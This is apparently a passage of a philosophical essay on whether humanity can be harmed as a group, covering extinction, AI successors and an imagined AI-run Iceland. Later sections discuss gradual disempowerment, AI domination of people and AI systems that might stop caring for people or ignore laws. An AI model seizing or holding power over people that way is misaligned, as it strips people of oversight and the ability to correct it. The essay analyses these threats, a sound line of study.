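| A virus destroys reason | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
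| Everyone is wretched | No | No | No | Yes |
| Only uploads remain | Yes | No, if they carry on its culture | No | Yes |
| Each generation starts from scratch | No | Yes | No | Unclear |

The definitions also differ on who belongs to humanity. Bostrom's includes the uploads. The philosopher Toby Ord would count any new kind of moral agent that people create. Finneron-Burns excludes machines, even if they could do everything that people do. She draws on Bernard Williams's idea that it can matter to us that our species makes the discoveries, even though it may make no difference to the universe which species does.

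Her definition may capture what people want to preserve, but it makes humanity's welfare hard to discuss. If everyone were wretched, most people would say that things were going terribly for humanity, but on her definition humanity would no longer exist. A person whose life goes terribly is still a person, and it seems better to define humanity so that it can fare badly too.

Finneron-Burns also thinks the good of humanity can conflict with the good of individuals. For example, people now alive might have to give up a lot of comfort to prevent climate change from causing extinction. But that could just be a conflict between people alive now and people who will live later.

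### Does humanity act?

None of these groups is a group agent yet, because no procedure turns the opinions of eight billion people into a common judgment. The United Nations has procedures and may be an agent, but that doesn't make humanity one, because the UN's members are states. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so a majority could consist of countries with less than a tenth of the world's people.

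Ord nonetheless proposes that we think of humanity as an agent. His book *The Precipice* (2020) is about risks that could destroy humanity or its long-term potential. In *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a talk about the book, he says that humanity shows a lack of patience, prudence and wisdom by running such risks. He also sets out a "grand strategy" for humanity, which is to first make these risks low and keep them low, then take as long as it needs to reflect on which future would be best, and only then try to bring that future about.

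Ord's book describes humanity as "a group agent, comprising all of us over all time", in a passage that Sandberg (2025) quotes in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*. It isn't clear how literally Ord means this, because he adds that we could treat humanity's virtues and vices as morally fundamental or just as a useful way to diagnose our weaknesses. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord (2020) concedes that humanity "is not a coherent agent", but replies that other collective agents are also full of disagreement, and we still talk about a company's interests.

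This comparison leaves out what makes a company an agent. When directors disagree about a merger, they vote, and the company acts on the result. Humanity has no vote that settles whether it will cut emissions. Ord also told the interviewer Andy Fitch that we need to ask how a wiser humanity would act. That question makes sense even if humanity isn't an agent, just as lawyers can ask what a reasonable person would have done without supposing that this person exists.

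Ord also compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years and ours is about 200,000 years old, which is like being 16 in a life of 80 years. But in his talk he points out that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If humanity lasted 500 million years, it would now be like a baby about twelve days old. A teenager's stage of life doesn't depend on such guesses, because people have a normal lifespan and course of development. Humanity has neither, so we can't use the comparison to work out what it would mean for humanity to grow up well.

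Sandberg is more willing to treat humanity as something that acts. He cites agreements such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He thinks humanity doesn't control its actions well enough to be fully autonomous, because no authority stands above states, but that it might become autonomous in future. Yet he distinguishes having virtues from mattering morally for one's own sake. A corporation can be callous about the environment without feeling anything, and he finds it hard to imagine a civilization suffering while its members do fine. So even if Ord's proposal were literally true, it wouldn't show that humanity has interests. The proposal treats virtues as traits that help humanity flourish, so it already assumes that humanity can flourish.

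### Enemies on an island

Some philosophers think unorganized groups deserve more attention. Cripps (2011), in *Collectivities without Intention*, holds that people form a collectivity if they depend on one another to achieve a common goal or to satisfy a fundamental interest, such as life or health, even if they don't realize it. She imagines four members of rival gangs stranded on an island. They need to cooperate to find food and build shelter, but they would rather try to kill one another. On her view, they are still a collectivity. Two people who would merely get fitter by running together are not, because neither needs the other.

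Cripps suggests, without defending the idea, that humanity might also be a collectivity, since we all have an interest in preserving the environment and avoiding nuclear war and global economic collapse. The idea is fairly plausible for people alive today, but less so for humanity over time, because future people depend on us for their lives and health while we hardly depend on them for ours. In 1400, nobody in Peru depended on anybody in France, so on this account humanity may have become a collectivity only in the last few centuries, perhaps as late as the invention of nuclear weapons.

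Even today, isolated peoples are a problem for the idea that all humans depend on one another. The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Indian Ocean and drive away visitors, need the rest of us not to wreck the climate, but it isn't clear what we need from them. Cripps counts refraining from harm as a way of cooperating. That helps explain how people within a state depend on one another, since almost anyone could poison a reservoir, but a small tribe with bows and arrows can do very little to endanger the world.

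In Cripps's account, the fundamental interests belong to individuals. If the gang members kill one another, each loses his life, and she doesn't suggest that the foursome loses something too. She claims only that we can't express some truths, such as that a losing team regrouped, without referring to collectivities. Mutual dependence gives people a good reason to act together, but their interest is a shared one, like the cyclists' interest in a path.

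### The sinking boat

In *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, Wringe assumes that humanity isn't an agent and argues that it could still have obligations. He addresses the objection that we can be obliged to do only what we can do, and that only agents can do things. Wringe describes a boat that is taking on water close to land. Some passengers can swim and others can't. The crew can get the boat ashore if the swimmers jump out, but no swimmer can save it by jumping alone, and they have no time to organize themselves. If the swimmers stay aboard and the others drown, they can't excuse themselves by saying that they weren't an agent and so couldn't have helped, because they could have helped by jumping together.

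Wringe thinks agency would be too easy to acquire if the swimmers counted as an agent just because there was something they could do together. In 2017 the rival party leaders Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn could together make the British general election close, but they didn't form an agent. He also rejects a stricter account by the philosopher Felix Pinkert, on which people can do something together only if they have the right beliefs about the part each must play. Humanity would fail that test for most global problems, because people don't agree on what each of them needs to do.

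Another worry is that telling humanity what it ought to do seems pointless if it can't listen. Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, replies that a claim about an obligation needs an audience that can act on it, but the audience needn't be the one with the obligation. If small children at a theatre ought to be quiet, the people to tell are their parents. Similarly, if humanity ought to make sure that everyone has enough to eat, the people to tell are individuals, who can help set up institutions to do this.

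Even if Wringe is right that humanity can have duties, it may have no welfare. A newborn baby has interests but no duties, and the swimmers can have a joint duty even if nothing is good or bad for them as a group. But his argument also suggests that something might be good for people together without being good for a subject beyond those people. "They could have saved the boat" is true of the swimmers together but not of each one, and it doesn't require an agent beyond the swimmers.

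### The common good of a species

*The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* proposes something similar as a third option. The other two are adding up the members' welfare and holism, the view that a species does well by surviving and functioning as a species.

In *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, Sandler and Crane (2006) criticize the philosopher Lawrence Johnson's holist view. Johnson argued that *Homo sapiens* is a living thing with interests of its own, and that only respect for those interests can explain our concern for future generations. Sandler and Crane accept that a species is a single thing with organisms as its parts, but a Styrofoam cup is also a single thing with parts, so this isn't enough to give a species interests. They doubt that a species is alive in a sense that matters, since it is much less cohesive than an organism. They also argue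 that a species can't always have an interest in staying as it is, because it may have to change to survive.

They conclude that a species' interests, if it has any, are to last a long time, have a large population and adapt well. By this standard, 50 billion miserable people could be better for *Homo sapiens* than five billion happy ones. Johnson's argument also doesn't rely on anything unique to humans, so it would give the species *E. coli* as strong a claim on us as our own species has.

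On the third view, the good of a species is the common good of its members. This includes the members' welfare, so far as it depends on structural features of the species such as its social organization. It also includes those features, so far as they support the members' welfare. The 50 billion miserable people would therefore not be a success.

The proposal concerns animals, but it may fit people even better, because so much of our welfare depends on what other people have done. Eradicating smallpox took worldwide cooperation, and everyone born since is safer because of it. A pleasant nap hardly depends on the rest of the species, so it adds to the sum of people's welfare but not to their common good.

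Suppose everyone has a welfare of 10, of which 6 comes from shared things such as language, science and friendship. A century later, everyone has a welfare of 12, but only 2 comes from those sources, because people live comfortably alone and take little part in one another's lives. For a population of the same size, total welfare has risen, but the part that belongs to the common good has fallen. A view that equates a group's good with this part is non-reductive in the sense that the group's good could change while its members stayed equally well off, although everything the view counts is good for somebody.

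It is less clear why the decline should matter. The shared structures counted only because they supported people's welfare, and people now get more welfare from elsewhere. Pruss (2022) suggests a possible answer, which is that the achievements of the human species, such as landing on the Moon and proving the Poincaré conjecture, are part of each person's flourishing. He compares this to the pride that Poles rightly take in Copernicus. He doubts that it is because we all contributed, since many of us weren't alive for the Moon landing in 1969.

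If Pruss is right, people lose something when humanity stops achieving things, even if they never notice. This is hard to believe about a shepherd who has never heard of the Poincaré conjecture. The loss would also be to individuals, which a value individualist can accept. The common-good view doesn't need humanity to be a separate subject either. "Good for humanity" can mean "good for people together", which is probably what many people mean by it.

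### Comparing humankind with a state

A stronger claim, that humankind is a welfare subject in its own right, depends on humankind having one of the features that might give a group welfare. Humankind is a worse candidate than a state for agency and consciousness because it coordinates much less. It also has no function from selection or design, since it never competed with other humankinds and nobody set it up. It does maintain itself in a loose sense, because people keep one another alive through farming, trade and medicine.

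Humankind persists more securely than a state. A conqueror can abolish a state, and a state can split up, as Czechoslovakia did. Humankind has no neighbours to conquer it, and it would split only if people divided into separate species or lost all contact with one another. Sandler and Crane think that only persisting things can have interests, but rocks also persist, so persistence alone doesn't show that humankind has interests.

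| Test | Humankind | Confidence | An organized state | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | No, though a world federation could change this | High | Yes | Fairly high, since some philosophers think group agency is a fiction |
| Consciousness | No | Fairly high | Probably not | Moderate |
| Function | None from selection or design, and only a weak one from self-maintenance | Moderate | Yes, though people disagree about what it is for | Fairly high |
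| Persistence | Yes, as a species or historical community, but not as the set of people now alive | High | Yes, with unclear cases when it splits or loses its institutions | High |

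## Would extinction or replacement by AI harm humanity if no individual were harmed?

If humankind has no welfare of its own, nothing can be bad for it, including its own extinction. Yet most people think extinction would be terrible, and not only because of the deaths. To test whether this belief involves a harm to humanity, we need cases in which humanity seems to end without any harm to individuals:

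- **No Successors.** Everyone alive freely decides not to have children. People live long, contented lives, machines look after them in old age, and the last person dies peacefully.
- **Conscious Successors.** The same thing happens, but people leave behind conscious AI systems that flourish for millions of years.
- **Unfeeling Successors.** The AI systems do everything that the conscious ones would do, but they feel nothing.

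If humanity's existence has impersonal value, its end might be bad in these cases without being bad for humanity.

### Dying out and being gone

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, a process that could involve war, famine and grief, from being extinct, the state that follows. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the process, while on further-loss views humanity's absence is also bad. Pro-extinctionists think humanity's absence would be better than its continued existence, though most of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

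In No Successors, nothing about the process of going extinct is bad, so an equivalence theorist has nothing to regret. Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable from a utilitarian point of view.

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) uses Scanlon's test of what people could reasonably reject to assess whether causing extinction would be wrong. She considers four possible reasons it might be: that extinction would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, or traumatize them. She accepts only the last two, because the only objections that count under Scanlon's test are those that particular people could make on their own behalf. On her view, the last generation would do nothing wrong by letting humanity end if its members neither suffered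 nor minded.

Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that this assumes people can't be harmed by never existing. If the assumption is false, No Successors has an enormous number of victims. But those victims would be individuals, so this wouldn't show that humanity was also a victim.

### The people who never live

Parfit compared peace with a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war removes humanity's whole future. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that this future might contain 500 trillion people, assuming that humanity lasts another ten million years, people live for 100 years, and about five billion are alive at once.

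If good lives make the world better, preventing so many future ones is an enormous loss. The value of those lives is enough to explain the loss, without assuming that it harms humanity itself. It doesn't harm the people who would have lived, because they never exist.

If only the number and quality of lives matter, as this account holds, it makes no difference whether a trillion people live all at once or over a very long history. Many people dislike this consequence, but Handfield accepts it in *A good exit*. He imagines a population the size of New York's that lasts a short time and one the size of Swindon's that lasts much longer, with equally good lives in both, and sees no reason to prefer either history.

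### Something worth preserving

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) defends a different reason to keep humanity going. He thinks that capacities such as reasoning, making art and responding to moral reasons give humanity final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. On his view, the right response to this value is to want humanity to last, not to create as many people as possible, just as people who treasure the Great Sphinx want to preserve it rather than have more Sphinxes. Finneron-Burns replies that humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. So Frick needs to explain why valuing humanity gives us a reason to create at least some new people.

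Humanity could have final value without having any welfare, so Frick can say that No Successors is bad without making humanity a victim.

Frick's account appeals to people who think that adding happy lives to the world is neither good nor bad. But Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that this neutrality can cancel other values. Here are three possible outcomes:

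| Outcome | Afryea's welfare | Beom-seok's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | Never exists |
| Q | 6 | 1 |
| R | 5 | 5 |

If adding Beom-seok is neutral, R isn't better than P. But R is better than Q, because the same two people exist in both and R has a larger total, shared equally. So Q can't be better than P, or R would be too. Q differs from P only by a benefit to Afryea and the addition of Beom-seok's supposedly neutral life, so that life must cancel the benefit. Similarly, the neutral lives of future people might cancel the value of humanity's survival.

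Mogensen also doubts that humanity clearly deserves to be preserved. Robert Nozick suggested that after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Humans are driving other species extinct at a rate comparable to past mass extinctions, which should trouble anyone who wants to preserve valuable things.

### How much could humanity's own value weigh?

*Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo 2024) presents a more general problem for views on which humanity has value of its own, in addition to the value of future lives. Extinction would surely be better than an endless future of misery, so humanity's own value must have a limit. Fanciullo assumes that extinction would also be better than a future in which every life is barely not worth living, but worse than one in which every life is barely worth living. If we move from the better future to the worse one by making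 one life at a time slightly worse, survival must at some point stop being better than extinction.

Suppose there will be 1,000 future lives, each worth either 1 or −1. If humanity's own value is 1, it makes survival better than extinction when 500 lives are good and 500 are bad. But if 499 are good and 501 are bad, the lives total −2, and adding humanity's value still leaves −1. Humanity's value would then only break ties, and Frick presumably thought it mattered more than that.

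If humanity's own value is 301, survival is better as long as at least 350 of the lives are good. But Fanciullo sees no principled reason to set the figure at 301 rather than 201.

Perhaps some of these futures can't be ranked so precisely. Neither Einstein nor Bach seems to have been the greater genius, but they weren't exactly equal either, because one more good paper wouldn't have put Einstein ahead. Similarly, a future with slightly more bad lives than good ones might be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Fanciullo replies that such futures must still become worse than extinction at some point. The only natural point is where the last good life disappears, but one life among so many shouldn't matter that much.

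Fanciullo concedes that there may be a right answer that we can't identify, so the argument doesn't prove these views false, and it may not even count heavily against them. People who value both liberty and safety can't say exactly how much of one is worth how much of the other. Someone who cares only about welfare faces a similar problem, since they have to decide how many happy years make up for a year of agony before they can say whether a life is worth living. But if the objection works, it also works against adding humanity's own welfare to people's welfare, because humanity's welfare would need a weight, just as the theatre's good did.

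### What the last generation might lose

Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live normal lifespans but the Earth will be destroyed soon after we die. He expects most of us to be dismayed and to lose interest in much of what we do. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that in one sense our own survival matters less to us than humanity's. Sinclair (2020), in *Why should we care if humans die out?*, gives the examples of medical researchers and political activists, who may not expect to reach their goals in their lifetimes. Philosophy, literature and sport also get some of their value from belonging to traditions that will continue.

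Handfield models this by dividing a generation's welfare into two parts:

*w<sub>i</sub>*(*n*) = *p<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>i</sub>*(*n*)

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the welfare of generation *i*, *n* is the total number of generations, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the good that generation *i* produces and enjoys by itself, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the good it gets from later generations that carry on its projects. Suppose the present generation has 60 units of the first kind of good and would get 20 units of the second if another generation followed. Its welfare is then 80 if humanity continues and 60 if it doesn't.

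Some generation has to be the last. But continuing benefits the present generation and doesn't make the next one worse off, because its members would otherwise never exist (the non-identity problem). Handfield thinks this is the strongest reason to delay extinction. The same reasoning can also lead to a tragic choice. If the next generation's lives would be worth −40, the present generation would still gain 20 by having children, although it would be better overall if those children never existed. Handfield thinks humanity will almost certainly face this choice if it lasts long enough, because the Sun and other stars will eventually die.

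No Successors may therefore not be as harmless as it looks. A cancer researcher whose discoveries come too late to save anyone may have lost something, even if she enjoyed the work and never felt disappointed. To rule out such losses, we must suppose that the last generation values only things that can end with it, such as meals, gardens and friendships. Scheffler might doubt that such lives would be as good as ours, but any loss would be a loss to the people living them.

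### Can humanity lose its future?

Epicurus argued that death can't harm us because we aren't there to experience it. The usual reply is that death harms people by depriving them of the good they would otherwise have had. Suppose a woman dies at 30 with a lifetime welfare of 300, which would have been 800 if she had lived longer. Her death deprives her of 500, although she never experiences the loss. Perhaps extinction deprives humanity of its future in the same way, even if nobody in No Successors has any complaint.

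Extinction or replacement by AI could harm humanity without harming any individual only if humanity is a welfare subject, existed beforehand, and would otherwise have done well. Humanity meets the second condition if we mean the species or the historical community.

The third condition depends on what would have happened instead. Handfield points out that humanity can't last forever, so the alternative to extinction is only later extinction. We also have to decide how much later. Mogensen discusses McMahan's example of a young person killed by a bus. If we imagine that the bus had only injured her and she had died a few weeks later, her death seems to have deprived her of very little. McMahan suggests imagining that no accident happened. For No Successors, we should similarly imagine that people had wanted children, not that a few of them had changed their minds and delayed the end by a century.

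Even then, a longer future might not be better for humanity. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average welfare of 10, and 100 billion more would live with an average of 8 if humanity survived. If humanity's welfare is the average, it would fall from 10 to 9, so extinction would be better for humanity than survival, even though everyone in the future would have had a good life. Mogensen suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's film career might have been greater if he had retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*, and taken up winemaking. Similarly, someone who measures humanity's success by its average level of achievement might prefer that humanity end at its peak.

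The first condition is the main obstacle. Humanity as a whole has no aims or feelings and no function from selection or design, so there is little reason to think it is a welfare subject. A reductive theorist could still define humanity's welfare as the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. Extinction would then make humanity worse off, but only because of the missing lives that Parfit already counted, so adding the harm to humanity would count those lives twice.

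### Are AI successors still humanity?

In Conscious Successors, humanity may not end. Sauchelli points out that if some AI systems could be "some of us", a future in which only they survive might not be our extinction. This is easiest to argue for uploaded human minds, which Mogensen suggests would be human in some meaningful sense if they kept a psychology much like ours.

AI systems that didn't originate as uploads could also have a claim to be part of humanity. Children are new beings whom we create and teach, and nations accept immigrants. If AI systems speak our languages, remember our dead and finish our projects, they may relate to our culture much as our grandchildren will. Handfield thinks cultural continuity matters more than biological continuity. We wouldn't benefit if unrelated aliens happened to make the discoveries we had hoped our descendants would make, but we might if our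 cultural heirs made them.

But people can learn from a culture without joining it. Renaissance Italians studied ancient Greek philosophy but didn't become ancient Greeks. AI systems might know everything about us and still think of us roughly as we think of Neanderthals.

*A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) considers how a later entity can continue an earlier one, mainly using AI systems as examples. It notes that preserving something's structure doesn't settle whether the result is the same entity, and that changing the structure doesn't prove that the original has ended. So how closely AI successors resemble human minds doesn't settle whether humanity would continue through them.

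The framework also allows one thing to have several descendants, and assumes that whether one line of continuation leads to a descendant doesn't depend on what other lines exist. Suppose the people in Conscious Successors had kept having children. The AI systems could have had exactly the same relation to human culture, so if they continue humanity when people die out, they should also continue it alongside those children. Many people would find it more natural to call the children humanity and the AI systems its creation, which suggests that we are tempted to call the AI systems humanity partly because nobody else is left. A defender could reply that humanity would have two branches, as the Acadians may have had after some of them settled in Louisiana.

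Mogensen thinks the right definition depends on why we care about survival. Someone who wants to preserve something valuable that already exists will probably require successors to resemble us, while someone who cares more about which values govern the future can accept very strange successors, as long as they became strange for good reasons.

The Unfeeling Successors case is a problem for anyone who thinks continuing our culture is enough for humanity to survive. Machines without feelings could keep our universities open, prove new theorems and celebrate our holidays. If that is enough to continue the historical community, then humanity survives in this case too, but nothing is good or bad for any of its members, and that kind of survival seems hardly worth wanting.

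Some people, known as successionists, welcome the prospect of AI replacing humanity. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that such ideas can spread because thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and it is comforting to see our replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. That may explain why people believe in successionism, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, presents a dilemma for opponents of successionism. If they specify what makes things valuable, AI systems might have more of it than humans do. If they say instead that everyone should pursue their own desires, AI researchers will build powerful systems, which will then pursue their own desires and take over.

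Frick's view can answer the first half of the dilemma. We can have reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with something better, just as a museum shouldn't burn a good painting to make room for a great one. The second half is a prediction, and people who want humanity to survive can try to stop it from coming true.

### What is bad about each case?

The table applies each account to the three cases.

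| Account | No Successors | Conscious Successors | Unfeeling Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence views | Not bad | Not bad | Not bad |
| Finneron-Burns on wrongness | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Lost future welfare | Very bad | Not bad, if the successors fare as well as people would have | Very bad |
| Humanity's final value | Bad | Bad, unless the successors continue humanity | Bad, unless culture alone preserves what was valuable |
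| Reasons of the living | Bad, if people's projects needed successors | Not bad, if the AI systems carry those projects on | Bad for projects that were meant to benefit or move someone |
| Harm to humanity itself | Bad for humanity, if it can have welfare | Bad for humanity, if it can have welfare and the successors don't continue it | Much the same, though a humanity with no conscious members may have no welfare to lose |

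Lost welfare, final value and the reasons of living people can each explain why extinction would be bad without assuming that humanity has a welfare of its own. Conscious Successors is the best case for telling these explanations apart. If the AI systems fare better than people would have and carry on everyone's projects, but you still think something terrible has happened, your reason is probably closest to Frick's, which is that you want humanity itself to continue, whether or not its end would be bad for it.

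## Could an AI-run future set humanity back while everyone fares well?

People might also survive but leave the running of the world to AI. Suppose that a century from now, AI systems manage nearly every firm, court and government well, and everyone is healthier, richer and more content than people are today. People still choose whom to marry, where to live and whether to learn the cello, but they no longer make large-scale decisions. Iceland's parliament still meets, but its members pass whatever the AI systems draft. Nobody has lied to them or threatened them. They do it because the last few times they changed a bill, it went badly.

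*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over events and have no realistic means of getting it back, so delegating decisions is not enough. A parliament that lets a central bank set interest rates keeps its power because it can change the law. The Icelanders have the same legal right, but nobody understands the AI systems well enough to run the country without them.

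### What do the warnings say we would lose?

In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues described what they call gradual disempowerment, which could begin much like this. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. A government that lives off taxes on its citizens' wages has to keep those citizens reasonably healthy and cooperative. A government that lives off taxes on AI companies' profits could neglect them and still collect its revenue. Competition would still push everyone to replace people with AI. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a company's board overrules its AI and the share price then plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. All this could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its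 power and irrecoverably lose its potential, which they consider an existential catastrophe.

Most of this argument is about risks to people. If institutions no longer need us, they may stop looking after us, and in the worst case we die out. That is a good reason to doubt that the happy Icelanders would stay happy, but it doesn't imply that anything bad has happened to humanity while they are happy. The phrase about lost potential could mean either that the future will contain fewer good things than it might have, as in Parfit's argument about extinction, or that humanity itself will miss out. The first reading is enough to support the warning. 80,000 Hours also grants that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with benevolent AI in charge of flourishing people.

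Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms that disempowerment could take:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the ability to build flourishing lives, for example because AI systems have taken the resources they need.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

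Nobody in the AI-run Iceland is incapacitated, but if the rest of the world is like Iceland, humanity has been disenfranchised. Domination is harder to judge. A good basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they consent and the coach uses the power to help them. But on a view that Bales takes from Pettit's work on political freedom, illegitimate power dominates people even if its holder never uses it.

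Bales imagines a future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and AI systems build a civilization across the rest of the Milky Way. People could govern themselves and flourish, yet have no say in nearly everything that happens in the galaxy. He leaves open whether this would count as disempowerment, and mostly sets aside whether such outcomes are bad.

Bales describes disenfranchisement as a loss to the species, which makes it sound like a harm to humanity as a group. But on his definition, it is the loss of all human control over civilization, which is different from humanity ceasing to govern itself. Rule by a single human dictator would not count, because a human would still be shaping civilization, even though almost everyone else would be as powerless as the Icelanders.

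### Has anything gone worse for Iceland?

On a reductive view, both Iceland and humanity are doing better than ever, because everyone in them is.

On desire theories, an AI-run future sets a group back only if it frustrates the group's aims. Humanity has no aims as a group, but Iceland does, and it is achieving many of them, such as low unemployment and healthy fish stocks. It may also have wanted to remain a country that its citizens govern. But a state's aims are whatever its procedures settle on, and AI systems now operate those procedures. List and Pettit's definition of an agent does not require a state's officials to be human. If Iceland no longer aims at government by its citizens, then on the simple desire theory it may be getting everything it wants.

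The answer is similar for most institutions on an account based on functions, because the hospitals cure more patients and the courts clear their backlog. For juries, it depends on what their function is. If it is to reach accurate verdicts, software may do the job better, but if people kept juries because they let citizens judge one another, an AI court doesn't perform that function.

Perfectionism is the most promising theory for someone who thinks Iceland has lost out. On Patterson's account, a group does well by realizing its own story through autonomous action, and Icelanders have long told a story about their ancient parliament. The account doesn't cover humanity, which isn't a group agent. Even for Iceland, the loss depends on whether the AI systems are part of the state. If AI officials are organs of the state, as civil servants are, Iceland still governs itself even though its people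 have stopped governing, just as a firm keeps its autonomy when it hires better managers. Patterson also limits the account to group agents that consist only of persons. Unless the AI systems are persons, the account may no longer apply to the Icelandic state once they become part of it.

### "We never had control"

The most direct objection is that humanity has never governed itself. As the engineer Edward Lee writes in *Are We Losing Control?*, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He finds it absurd to suppose that the 7.8 billion people then alive collectively controlled anything. In his view, technology evolves much as living things do. He quotes the French philosopher Alain, who observed that builders of fishing boats in Brittany copy the boats that come back, so in a sense the sea designs them. Lee thinks software engineers have about as much control over the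 results of their work as those boatbuilders did.

History offers larger examples. In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, Ben Garfinkel points out that nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, that states would grow more complex or that slavery would become common. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* attributes the rise of farming to competition, which can push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. People may not even have known what was happening. *The choice transition* gives the example of cheese, which people made long before they knew about bacteria. Such customs spread because they worked, whether or not anyone understood why.

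In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) rate humanity's collective abilities more highly. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They concede that humanity has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no system designed to pursue them, but they think it can collectively set and revise goals. Like Sandberg, they point to the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals.

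The ban was an impressive achievement, but governments negotiated it, and it shows only that people can sometimes steer events together. Lee accepts something close to this when he says that gentle nudges can turn a supertanker. The objection is about right if it means that humanity has never governed itself as one agent, but too strong if it means that people have never had collective influence.

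According to Kulveit and colleagues, people in an AI-run world would still lose the leverage that comes from being needed. Nobody chose farming, for example, but it spread through what people did, and any ruler who wanted grain needed farmers. That leverage isn't the same as governing, though, and it belonged to farmers, voters and workers, many of whom used it against one another.

Assadi thinks three things could in principle stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between many countries, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. A world that AI systems ran well might have the first or the second. History might then follow a plan for the first time, though not one that belonged to humanity.

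### Can humanity lose a chance?

Someone could reply that humanity would lose the chance to govern itself one day. Ord's grand strategy relies on that chance, and permanent rule by AI would end it.

It isn't obvious that something can lose out by failing to become a subject. If a flood stops two friends from opening a bakery, this is bad luck for the friends but not for the bakery, which never existed. Humanity already exists, so a closer comparison might be a baby born without the capacity for consciousness, which an operation could provide. If the baby never has the operation, many people would say that it has missed out on a life, even though the consciousness requirement implies that nothing had yet been good or bad for it. But if a wizard could make a chair conscious and doesn't, nobody feels sorry for the chair. Perhaps the difference is that babies normally become conscious and chairs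 don't. Humanity has no normal course of development, so in this respect it seems more like the chair.

Takahashi gives the reply a little more support by suggesting that if groups can only ever have a welfare of zero, their inability to do better might be bad for them. Losing the chance to acquire that ability could then be bad for them too. But Takahashi is discussing organized groups and takes no position on other kinds.

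It is also unclear who would have benefited from a world federation. If people had founded one, it might have been a new agent, as a company is when its founders set it up. AI would then have prevented the federation from existing, and the federation would have no more complaint than Ben, the islander who is never born under the Depletion Policy. To say that humanity lost its chance, we have to assume that the federation would have been humanity itself in a more mature form.

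### What individuals might have lost

If we sense that something has gone wrong in Iceland, we may be responding to what individuals have lost. Lovett and Riedener think people have an interest in taking part in a group that acts successfully, and the Icelanders belong to a successful state but hardly take part in it. Losing that role can matter even though one voter among a quarter of a million never had much influence. A singer in a large choir has little influence on the sound, but would still mind if loudspeakers replaced the choir. As in the valley, people can suffer such losses while gaining in other ways, so a former mayor may be healthier than ever and still miss deciding where the bridge should go.

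*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a more serious loss. It compares people without autonomy to slaves, who live under someone else's control, and says that such people give up deciding what to believe and whom to love. The Icelanders seem to decide these things for themselves, but they may not. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on roughly 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one shifted users' political attitudes, and the shift lasted after they switched back. If AI systems had produced the Icelanders' contentment in a similar way, it would be much less reassuring. This doesn't mean that relying on AI is always bad for people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people lose power through their everyday use of AI, doesn't treat deferring to AI as a problem in itself.

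The Icelanders' welfare is also insecure, because it depends on the AI systems' continuing goodwill. Even if the chance that the systems stop caring about people is only 1 percent each year, the chance that they keep caring for a century is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. Pettit's view implies that something would be wrong even without this risk, because a slave with a reliably kind master is still a slave. Bales cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who makes this argument about friendly AI. A group of AI systems could address both worries by building institutions that limit what any of them can do to people.

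Finally, the loss might be impersonal. Perhaps the world is better when people make their own history, including their own mistakes, even if nobody is better off as a result. Someone who thinks so can regret the AI-run future without claiming that it harms any person or humanity as a whole.

### Would legal protection be enough?

Some people think collective powerlessness could be tolerable as long as the law protects individuals. You are already powerless compared with everyone else put together. If they all decided to rob you, you couldn't stop them, but you probably don't worry about it because the law protects you. Retired people live comfortably on savings and pensions although nobody needs their labour. In the same way, people might own property and have secure rights in a world where AI systems held most of the power.

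Suppose that people and AI systems each own half the world's wealth, and that people's wealth grows by 2 percent a year while the AI systems' wealth grows by 5 percent. After a century, people would be about seven times as rich as before but would own only about 5 percent of the total. Whether that is a disaster depends on whether the AI systems obey the law. Today, the police who protect people need the same laws themselves, and the governments that employ them need taxpayers. AI systems might need neither the laws nor us, and if they were much more powerful than we are, we could hardly enforce the laws against them.

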